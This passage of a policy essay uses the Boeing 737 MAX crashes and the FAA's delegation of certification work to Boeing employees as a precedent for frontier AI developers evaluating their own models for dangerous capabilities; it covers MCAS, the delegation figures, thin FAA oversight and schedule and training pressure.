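# The Boeing 737 MAX and Delegated Aircraft Certification as a Precedent for AI Developers Testing Their Own Models

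## What is the 737 MAX case, and why is it cited about AI?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a single-aisle passenger jet first approved in 1967 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation. Two of them crashed less than five months apart, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a software function repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, and investigators began to examine how the aircraft had been approved. People outside aviation cite the case because Boeing's own employees had made many of the safety findings on the FAA's behalf. It comes up particularly in discussions of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they test their own products for dangerous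 abilities.

### A new aircraft on an old approval

Boeing built the MAX as a derivative, meaning a new model based on one the regulator has already approved. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes it as the 12th derivative of the 1967 original. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017, and the Malaysian airline Malindo Air flew the first paying passengers that May. To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing offered airlines larger engines that burned less fuel. It also wanted the MAX to handle and feel to pilots just like the previous generation of 737, the NG.

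The engines made that difficult. Because of their size, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward than on the NG, and in a few conditions (close to a stall, or in hard turns) the control column became lighter to pull than the regulations permit. The FAA (2020) noted in its review of the aircraft that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the rule still applies. Boeing met it with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle rose past a limit, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to tip the nose down, and a pilot pulling back felt a heavier column. One command could move the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds at the system's rate of 0.27 degrees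 a second.

### The two flights

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. On both flights that sensor gave a false, high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The pilots moved the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. When a pilot released the switch, though, MCAS reset, and five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, it issued another command. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position, so several in a row could move it too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the column. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted more than 20 activations on the Indonesian flight and four on the Ethiopian one. A pair of switches could cut electric power to the stabilizer,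 but to know to use them a crew had to recognise the problem amid many other warnings, and neither the manual nor the training given to the pilots of the first flight had mentioned MCAS.

That first flight, Lion Air 610, left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board and crashed into the Java Sea minutes later. A diver also died in the recovery work. The fault had appeared the day before, after a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the left sensor with a refurbished one that an earlier repair had left misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in his log entry, so the next morning's pilots did not know the remedy. The FAA concluded from the Denpasar flight that an average crew with no prior awareness of the fault could handle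 it with existing procedures. That inference is considerably weaker because, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the person who recognised the problem was a third pilot riding in the jump seat with no flying to do.

Nobody who investigated the Lion Air crash attributed it to software alone. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that they defined a contributing factor as an event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

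On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators disagree about whether its pilots had been informed about MCAS. Ethiopia's investigators faulted the lack of MCAS documentation for flight crews. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), called this misleading because Boeing had given the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions on to pilots but had not ordered formal training. The NTSB also argued that a crew that managed the event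 well under the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. The common claim that nobody had told the pilots about MCAS is therefore right for the Lion Air crew but too strong for the Ethiopian crew, whose airline had written instructions.

The two investigations also differed over the sensor. According to the state news agency ENA (2022), Ethiopia's transport minister said that nothing was wrong before takeoff and that the sensor failed immediately afterward. The NTSB found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the final report omitted this evidence. Either way, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS then issued repeated commands.

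China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA acted on 13 March, three days after the crash, once satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link with Lion Air. The aircraft stayed on the ground in the United States for some 20 months. The fixes that the FAA accepted in November 2020 are a fair guide to what had been wrong:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
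- It fires once for each episode of high angle of attack, and releasing the trim switch no longer resets it.
- It stops at a limit that leaves the pilot enough control to hold the nose up with the column alone.

FAA staff made every finding on the new MCAS design themselves, and the whole review took them more than 60,000 hours. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original approval complied with the regulations. In response, the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasoned that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself needs repair.

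### Four certificates, and which one each dispute concerns

News that Boeing or the FAA "certified" an aircraft can refer to any of several approvals. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design. An amended type certificate approves a change to an earlier design, and the FAA granted one for the MAX in March 2017. A production certificate, which rests on the factory and its quality controls, approves a manufacturer to build aircraft to a design that already has a type certificate. An airworthiness certificate, issued at the very end of production, confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

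The argument over MCAS concerns the amended type certificate. Every MAX built to the 2017 design had the same weakness, however well it was assembled. An inspector who examined a finished plane in 2018 could have found nothing out of place, because MCAS was part of the design the FAA had approved. The argument over the door plug, a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, concerns manufacturing rather than design. The relevant approval is the production certificate, along with the FAA's inspection of the assembly line.

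The powers that the FAA took from Boeing and later returned were for issuing airworthiness certificates. Boeing held them under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an FAA programme that lets a company's own staff perform certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). Over the next eight months, inspectors reported comparable results in Boeing's weeks and their own, so the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

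Press accounts do not always keep these episodes apart. AeroCorner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787 Jets as Airworthy* (2026) identifies the right approval but says Boeing lost it after the 2024 door-plug failure, while the FAA dates the loss to 2019 and 2022. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes* correctly reports that Boeing lost the right to approve "individual MAX planes" in 2019. The July decision changed who makes the final check on each aircraft. It gave Boeing no new say over whether a design is safe, which was the issue in the crashes.

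### How AI developers test their own models

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, their staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something seriously harmful. For biological weapons, they may ask the model expert-level laboratory questions, or compare how far people get on a task with and without its help. For computer attacks, they may test whether it can break into a simulated network. The developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said in published policies that they will add safeguards or stop. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives someone with only basic scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters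 that block certain requests, or tighter security around the model's weights, the file of numbers someone would have to steal to run a copy.

Interpreting test scores takes judgement. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers asked in the wrong way or gave it poor tools. A model that passes may still be of little use to a real attacker, who has to do much more than answer questions. The developer's staff weigh these possibilities, decide whether the model has reached a threshold, and report the tests and their conclusions in a system card, a document published with the model. The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions. Outside testers, some from government institutes and some from private groups, often see a model before its release, but largely on terms the developer has agreed to. No US agency issues a type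 certificate, or anything like one, for an AI model, so the release decision is ordinarily the developer's own.

### The comparison

Some writers on AI policy compare the two industries because in both, the party that gains from approval supplies the evidence of safety. Boeing could not sell the MAX without an amended type certificate, and its engineers did the analysis and much of the testing that supported the certificate. Some of its employees then judged that work for the FAA while Boeing paid them. An AI developer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and its own staff choose the tests, run them and interpret the scores.

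None of this makes the evidence false. The people who built a thing usually know it best, and an outsider who tested it without their help might well learn less. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff found that the arrangement during the MAX programme had "inherent conflicts of interest" that put passengers at risk. For both aircraft and AI models, the question is what outsiders would need to see, or be able to do, before they could rely on safety evidence from people whose employer profits from a favourable answer.

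## How did Boeing employees come to act for the FAA?

Employees of aircraft manufacturers had been making decisions on the FAA's behalf for decades before Boeing designed the MAX. By then, there had been changes in who chose these employees and how easily they could talk to the FAA.

### From appointed individuals to a company unit

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA hand certification work to qualified people outside the government, including the tests and inspections that come before a certificate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA remains responsible for the result no matter how much of the work it delegates.

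The FAA has used some form of delegation for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement, it appointed private individuals as designated engineering representatives. Some were consultants who would work for any client, and others were employed by a manufacturer. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. Boeing employees were therefore approving Boeing's work for the government, with the same conflict of interest, well before the programme under which Boeing certified the MAX.

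The FAA created that programme, the ODA, through a rule it published in October 2005 and took four years to implement fully. The rule merged several earlier kinds of delegation, lengthened the list of tasks the FAA could delegate, and let more organisations take part. The FAA now authorises a company (the "ODA holder"), which forms a unit of its own staff to do the work. When it wrote the rule, the FAA expected many of the individual designees at large firms such as Boeing to give up their personal appointments and join these units. Boeing called its unit members "authorized representatives" during the MAX programme, and they appear in later documents as "engineering unit members".

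Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a company with long experience of delegated work could appoint the people who acted for the FAA, with minimal FAA involvement, and Boeing qualified. By November 2011, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, had reported that the ODA program "significantly reduced" the FAA's role in approving these people.

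The new system also put Boeing managers and advisers between the unit members and the FAA, partly to cut the number of questions reaching the agency's specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a unit member with a difficulty had to try to solve it inside the unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with FAA engineers only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. Afterwards the member had to submit a summary of the conversation to the unit. Designees had previously had a regular FAA contact, and the reviewers thought the new procedure might discourage people from raising concerns.

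Boeing employed the unit members, paid their salaries and benefits, supervised them and appointed them. Because it also managed the unit, it presumably had as much say over who stayed as over who joined. The FAA's best-known sanction against the company has been to withdraw a whole function rather than remove individual members, as it did with airworthiness certificates in 2019. The FAA also authorises the unit for a fixed term, and last renewed the authorisation in May 2025, for three years. FAA rules require a company to let its unit members work free of undue pressure, meaning employer interference with their judgement on the FAA's behalf, but 39% of Boeing's unit members reported such pressure in a survey the company conducted in 2016.

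### One project, from application to certificate

Boeing applied on 30 June 2012 to certify the first MAX model, and the FAA then had to decide which rules the plane must meet. Because the MAX was a derivative of the 737, certification would cover only the parts Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected. Some of the rules dated from the 737's original approval in 1967, some from the date of application, and some from the years between. Boeing also chose to meet a few later rules.

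Boeing and the FAA then divided the work into certification plans, each setting out how the company would show that some part of the aircraft met the rules. They agreed on 93 plans, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) by the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process. The Transportation Secretary appointed the committee after the crashes. It described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and its account is correspondingly friendlier to the FAA than the House staff's.

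For each plan, the FAA decided whether its own people would make the findings (retained) or Boeing's unit members would (delegated). The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the principle was to delegate designs that were well understood or low in risk, so that FAA staff could concentrate on whatever was safety-critical or new. To judge which designs were which, the FAA relied largely on Boeing for information about them. The Special Committee acknowledged that the details Boeing supplied early in the process shaped the decision on which items needed direct FAA involvement. This reliance seems to be the weakest point in the process, because an agency that judges risk from the applicant's description can, in good faith, delegate something dangerous that the description makes sound routine.

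Other authorities have published criteria for what an applicant must bring to their attention, usually based on how critical or novel the item is, or on past experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how items were chosen to go to the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (the Boeing oversight office), the FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit. The FAA could also delegate more later, as its confidence in the design and in Boeing's unit grew.

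Boeing's engineers then produced the evidence, which included safety analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests. In certification terms, the applicant *shows* compliance and the FAA *finds* it. On a retained item, Boeing submitted its data and an FAA specialist decided whether the data met the rule. On a delegated item, a member of Boeing's unit made that decision instead.

Even when the FAA keeps an approval for itself, a unit member can be involved. In other companies' units, a member signs a statement recommending that the FAA approve the data. Boeing's manual omitted this step for the flight-test reports that the FAA had retained, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to require it.

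Finally, the FAA was supposed to review the unit's work, focusing on the areas of greatest risk, and to audit the unit on site and on paper. If the design met the minimum standards, the agency issued the certificate in its own name. Certifying the MAX took a little under five years. The certificate did not show how many of the underlying findings the FAA had made and how many Boeing's unit had made.

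### How much the FAA delegated

Several percentages circulate about Boeing's share of the work, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (28 of 87) | MAX certification tasks the FAA delegated to Boeing in 2013 | Inspector General, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| 38% (35 of 93) | MAX certification plans the FAA judged fit to delegate at first | Special Committee |
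| About 40% | MAX certification plans whose acceptance the FAA delegated at first | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| 87% (79 of 91) | MAX certification tasks the FAA had delegated by November 2016 | Inspector General, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| About 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 | Inspector General, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |

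The three starting figures have such similar totals that they probably describe the same situation at slightly different times or under slightly different definitions. It is fair to say that Boeing began with between a third and two fifths of the plans.

The rise is much more striking than the disagreement about where it began. By the Inspector General's count, the FAA kept 59 items in 2013 and 12 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. Some of the delegated items were important. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the 87% included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS. But the 87% figure counts every plan equally, whatever its size or danger, so it does not show that Boeing did 87% of the checking or that the FAA's 12 items were trivial.

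The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that, for some parts of the MAX, the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept the plans for how the company would show compliance, as well as judge the results. The reviewers did not examine every other company's unit, but from what they saw, the FAA did not commonly delegate the acceptance of plans.

The 94% covers four manufacturers in 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX, so it describes how the system normally worked rather than the MAX in particular. Some papers on AI instead repeat a figure of 96%, which appears to come from 2019 press reports about the share of its own work that Boeing was certifying by 2018. If so, it describes Boeing's work in general, as the 94% does for the four manufacturers, and the 87% is the better figure for Boeing's share of the MAX.

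### Forty-five people and fifteen hundred

Engineers in the FAA's Boeing oversight office in Seattle made the findings that the agency had retained and also supervised the Boeing unit that made the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff in the office, including 24 engineers, and about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit, or more than 60 for each engineer. The Inspector General's June 2020 report lists 42 staff, including 23 engineers and three inspectors, which barely changes the ratio.

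The ratio alone can be misleading, because supervising a unit does not mean checking each member's work, and the FAA could call on specialists elsewhere in the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings about the office's staff are more informative. Only six of the 24 engineers were senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of certification. The reviewers could not determine how many of the others were also new, but they noted that training a large number of new engineers would take up the senior engineers' time.

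The two jobs also competed for engineers' time. A company is waiting for each finding the FAA retains, so audits are usually easier to postpone. A month before the MAX was certified, three unions representing the FAA's certification staff complained that the office concentrated on Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. Delegating more plans to Boeing should have freed FAA engineers to supervise, but it also gave them more to supervise and less first-hand knowledge of the design. The reviewers suspected that some engineers lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved in the work.

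### Why the FAA delegates at all

The best argument for delegation is expertise. As aircraft have grown more complex, the FAA has relied more on the knowledge of manufacturers' engineers. A regulator with a few dozen engineers could hardly employ a leading specialist in every system of five airliner families, and specialists hired away from Boeing would soon be out of date. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review sharply criticized the FAA's supervision of Boeing, but still held that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety." The foreign regulators on the panel had an interest in defending their own delegation systems, but they also had good reason to be angry with the FAA, so their support for the principle carries some weight.

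The other practical reason is the volume of work. The Special Committee reported that between 2013 and 2017 the FAA's certification service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates (approvals of modifications to existing designs), 10,340 approvals for new parts, and 1,809 directives to correct safety problems in aircraft, engines and parts already in use. If FAA staff had to make every finding themselves, the agency would need to be far larger or approvals would take far longer.

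Defenders of the system also cite its safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the Special Committee reported that the fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The improvement is real, but it is a poor test of how well the FAA certifies aircraft, because the rate covers only US airlines. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year (October 2018 to September 2019), but their 346 deaths were not counted because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. With roughly a billion passengers a year, including those deaths would have put the rate above 30.

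The record shows that flying on a US airline had become extremely safe, thanks to training, maintenance, air traffic control and technology as well as sound aircraft design. It is weak evidence of whether delegation made designs safer or less safe, because there is no comparable set of aircraft that the FAA certified without it. A long run of safe years also makes people confident in the process that seems to have produced it, a problem that the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified at both Boeing and the FAA.

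### Warnings before the crashes

The Inspector General audited the ODA programme in June 2011, less than two years after the FAA had finished introducing it, and called on the agency to strengthen its risk assessment and oversight. That November, in an annual list of the department's main management challenges, the same office reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties, and that some FAA offices were failing to track or deal with unit members who performed badly.

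Meanwhile, Congress and industry were pushing in the opposite direction. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with manufacturers on problems in its certification process, and the agency formed a committee to advise it. One co-chair was Ali Bahrami, who managed the FAA's directorate for large aircraft and later became the agency's head of aviation safety. The other was Christine Thompson, a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The committee reported in May 2012, and the FAA responded with plans to improve and expand the ODA programme. The FAA naturally consulted the people who knew the system best, but none of them had a primary interest in keeping the agency closely involved.

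The first public failure came in January 2013, when regulators grounded Boeing's new 787 after lithium batteries on two aircraft caught fire. The 787 did not fly passengers again for three and a half months. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not spotted the omission. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that not all of the 787's trouble came from the ODA. But the battery was a new technology in a safety-critical system, the kind of item the FAA was supposed to examine closely itself.

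In October 2015, with the MAX project in its fourth year, the Inspector General reported that the FAA still had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to supervise ODA companies. Its inspectors and engineers lacked the guidance and data to focus on the biggest risks, so many of the faults they recorded were minor, such as paperwork errors.

Two months later the FAA settled a group of enforcement cases against Boeing. Most concerned manufacturing and slow corrections, but investigators had also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had been representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to keep its promises. The agreement also barred the two most senior people in the ODA unit, whose job was to act for the FAA, from advocating for Boeing.

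The most direct warning came on 6 February 2017, about a month before the FAA certified the MAX, when the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME objected to a planned reorganisation in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2017). Their main objection was to a proposal to cut the share of certification resources devoted to the "critical path" from about 40% to 15%. The critical path consists of the steps a project cannot get past without the FAA. Under the proposal, FAA staff would do more of their checking afterwards, through audits.

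The unions thought audits were a poor substitute because an auditor might find a mistake only after airlines were flying the design in large numbers, if at all. They also thought it was against human nature to expect a company with a lot of money at stake to always make the right finding. As evidence, they described design faults that FAA engineers had caught on other projects, which they called "certification saves", and listed failures of self-regulation such as the 787, Volkswagen and the banks. That list already included the MAX because of its rudder system.

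The unions acknowledged their own interest in the plan, which would change their members' jobs. Their claims about staffing also seemed to conflict. In 2015, union representatives told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FAA had too few inspectors and engineers to watch its existing designees. Two years later, the unions argued that the agency had enough people to remain in the critical path because staffing had grown while the workload stayed level. Both claims could be true if the FAA was using its people badly, but its managers had some reason to find the message confusing.

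Those managers told the unions that they agreed about concentrating on the greatest risks and would address the detailed concerns later in planning. The unions replied that the managers had shown them no analysis of what might go wrong when engineers left the critical path. They saw one merit in the reorganisation, that it could separate oversight of companies from certification work and give oversight its own staff.

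The FAA went ahead and created a division to manage its designees in July 2017, after it had approved the MAX. The cut that most alarmed the unions came too late to affect that approval, but the weak supervision they described already existed while Boeing's unit members were making their findings.

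## How did schedule and cost pressure affect safety decisions?

The FAA's unions had warned that money could sway a company's findings, and there is good evidence of how much Boeing had at stake in the MAX. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee staff collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and interviewed the two managers who ran the programme. The records leave little doubt that Boeing was in a hurry and wanted to keep costs down. It is harder to show that haste or cost changed a safety judgement, and the evidence is much stronger for some decisions than for others.

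### A late answer to Airbus

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing did not seem worried at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets.

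In July American announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them neos, and also pledged to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing had by then decided to offer. Boeing had reversed its position in seven months when it announced the new model on 30 August 2011, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. Re-engining the 737 was faster than designing a new aircraft and also less expensive, at about $3 billion against about $10 billion by one industry analyst's estimate.

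Managers made sure people kept the schedule in mind. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme from 2013 to 2018, acknowledged that he had wanted countdown clocks in the conference room where senior managers held performance and technical reviews. The clocks counted down to the first aircraft's power-up in the factory and its first flight, on 30 January 2016. Leverkuhn called them "an excitement generator", but also said that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, remembered a clock as a way to keep everyone on schedule.

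The clocks on the wall are evidence that managers wanted people to think about the schedule, including during technical reviews. They do not prove that anyone skipped an analysis, since all big engineering projects have deadlines. Neither milestone was a safety approval, and the FAA did not certify the aircraft until more than a year after the first flight.

### The promise of no simulator training

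The goal of avoiding simulator training influenced the design more than the clocks did. The FAA decides how much training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft. Level A means reading written material, and Level B means taking a computer-based course. For the MAX, anything above Level B would have meant time in a simulator. In September 2013, Mark Forkner, a 737 technical pilot at Boeing, prepared a presentation that listed training "no greater than level B" among the programme's ground rules.

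Airlines cared about this because many of them would fly the MAX alongside the older 737 NG, and a pilot might fly both in one day. Simulators were also scarce. As late as January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the MAX and the earlier 737 interchangeably. Boeing would also cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required more than ten hours or required a simulator. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision on training until August 2016.

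The committee's staff put Boeing's exposure to Southwest at nearly $400 million, which seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without those, the rebate comes to $280 million, or $1 million for each of the 34 aircraft Southwest already had and the 246 it had firmly ordered. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the rebate would have been roughly 7% or 8% of that profit. Boeing could have afforded it, but Southwest was only one customer. Leverkuhn told the staff that if Boeing had missed the goal, a shortage of simulators would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service, and that compensating the airlines would have been the larger cost.

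Both managers played down the pressure. They said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and knew little about the contract, and Teal said a requirement above Level B "was never really a concern". Boeing's emails make that hard to accept in full. In February 2015 Forkner asked Teal and Leverkuhn to intervene with the FAA because the agency would not give even a preliminary view of the training level until late 2016. He called this a tremendous risk and thought a higher level would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. Teal may have been confident of getting Level B, but he had reason to know the consequences of missing it.

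Boeing also told the public in a July 2014 press release, two years before the FAA's provisional decision, that pilots certified on the NG would not need a simulator course. The FAA had not agreed to this, and a supplier's employee later wrote to the agency to ask whether it had. The more often Boeing repeated the promise, the harder it became for anyone inside the company to suggest a change that might break it.

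### Four decisions

The training goal's clearest effect on safety work was on how Boeing described MCAS. In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of risks to the programme. One was that the changes on the MAX might require more than 16 hours of Level B training, and one of the causes he listed was an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. A little over two weeks later, several employees met to discuss MCAS. According to an email summarising the meeting, if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing went on to present MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on earlier 737s.

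Boeing employees recorded their motive for playing down the novelty of MCAS, which was to limit certification work as well as training. Because the FAA relied largely on Boeing's descriptions when choosing what to examine itself, describing MCAS that way could reduce scrutiny without anyone falsifying a result.

The people at the meeting probably did not know MCAS was dangerous, since they met three years before Boeing gave it considerably more power over the stabilizer in 2016. Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known about the meeting. Nobody updated the preliminary safety assessment of MCAS after the 2016 change, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested a reason for this other than commercial pressure. It asked whether poor communication was partly to blame when a "relatively benign" system became a much more aggressive one.

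Boeing's motive for taking MCAS out of the pilots' manual is less clear. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a March 2016 email from Forkner to the FAA as evidence that Boeing thought pilots did not need to know MCAS existed. The training goal also gave Boeing a reason to leave MCAS out, since a manual entry on a new function raises the question of how pilots should train for it. Forkner wrote in 2014, before a briefing for the FAA, that Boeing wanted "to emphasize how similar the MAX will be to the NG".

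Boeing also had an engineering reason for not telling pilots about MCAS. It assumed that they would quickly notice and correct an unwanted MCAS command, in which case they hardly needed to know what had caused it. The legal outcomes on intent were mixed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

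Boeing also rejected a cockpit light for MCAS. New alerts of any kind conflicted with its goal of keeping pilot training at Level B or below. In a March 2014 email, a senior employee worried that some proposed warnings about roll and yaw might push training above that level. The employee wrote that Boeing had told all its customers this would not happen, and that exceeding Level B would have "very severe consequences for the MAX program". The email was not about MCAS, so it is evidence of the climate in which Boeing rejected the light but only indirect evidence of why.

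The fourth decision concerned synthetic airspeed. An aircraft normally measures its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters small tubes on the nose, with the pressure of the still air outside. If these measurements fail, a synthetic system estimates the speed from data such as GPS, wind, and the angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had one. In February 2013 a 737 technical pilot warned a colleague that making it standard on the MAX "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". A Boeing paper of March 2014 nevertheless recommended the system for both the NG and the MAX, as one of eight changes that might prevent pilots from losing control.

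An engineer later said in an internal Boeing complaint that managers had rejected the idea three times because of its cost and its effect on training. According to the Seattle Times, the engineer named Teal as having made the final decision. Leverkuhn said he first heard of the proposal through press reports, and that Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them.

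The motive is therefore well documented, at least for the technical pilot. Whether the system would have helped is less certain. It uses the angle of attack, so if it had suddenly stopped working, the Lion Air crew might have realized that a sensor had failed. The committee's staff claim only that this was possible, and they accept that the Ethiopian crew crashed despite diagnosing the problem correctly.

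### Concerns that stayed inside Boeing

These decisions were mostly about design and training, which are Boeing's business. Delegation adds the danger that someone inside the company will know of a problem that the regulator doesn't know about.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the result "catastrophic", the worst rating a failure can have. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and took the view that the regulations did not require it to. It continued to assume that pilots would react much faster.

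Engineers later raised other problems. In December 2015, one asked about tying MCAS to a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, others asked about the effect of false sensor readings and questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both crashes happened under similar conditions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had either inadequately addressed or dismissed the engineers' concerns.

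In its summary of these warnings, the committee calls the people who raised them engineers and does not say whether they were also unit members. A unit member who heard a concern was supposed to judge it on the FAA's behalf, while an engineer outside the unit had no duty to the FAA and would naturally take it to a manager. The emails are therefore good evidence that Boeing's engineers had noticed the problems, but weaker evidence that particular unit members failed in their duty.

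Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, made a more serious allegation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff. He claimed that flaws in the MAX's older crew-alerting system were "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA. If he is right, the flaws were deliberately concealed rather than just not passed on. But this is one former employee's account, and it concerns a different system from MCAS.

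### What unit members told Boeing in 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the more than 520 members who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had faced more than one situation that they thought might qualify. In their comments, members blamed heavy workloads, schedule pressure and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's own experts.

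The committee's account gives no response rate. If the unit was about as large at the time of the survey as in 2019, when it had 1,500 people, roughly a third of them answered. The 39% figure may be too high for the whole unit if people with a grievance were keener to reply, or too low if people who feared their managers stayed silent. Even if nobody who didn't reply had felt any pressure, the figure would still be about 13% of the unit.

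The survey also measured what people believed had happened to them, and did not establish whether anyone had approved something they should have refused. Boeing's unit covered all its airliners, and the published results are not specific to the MAX or to MCAS. They are best read as a warning about the conditions in which members worked while the MAX was going through certification.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, was asked about the 39% at a House hearing in October 2019. He replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. This is some reassurance, but employees can know how to report pressure and still feel it. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, gave a better answer. He said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members, followed up on problems and carried out audits, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's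 actions and agreed with them.

### How dual loyalty works

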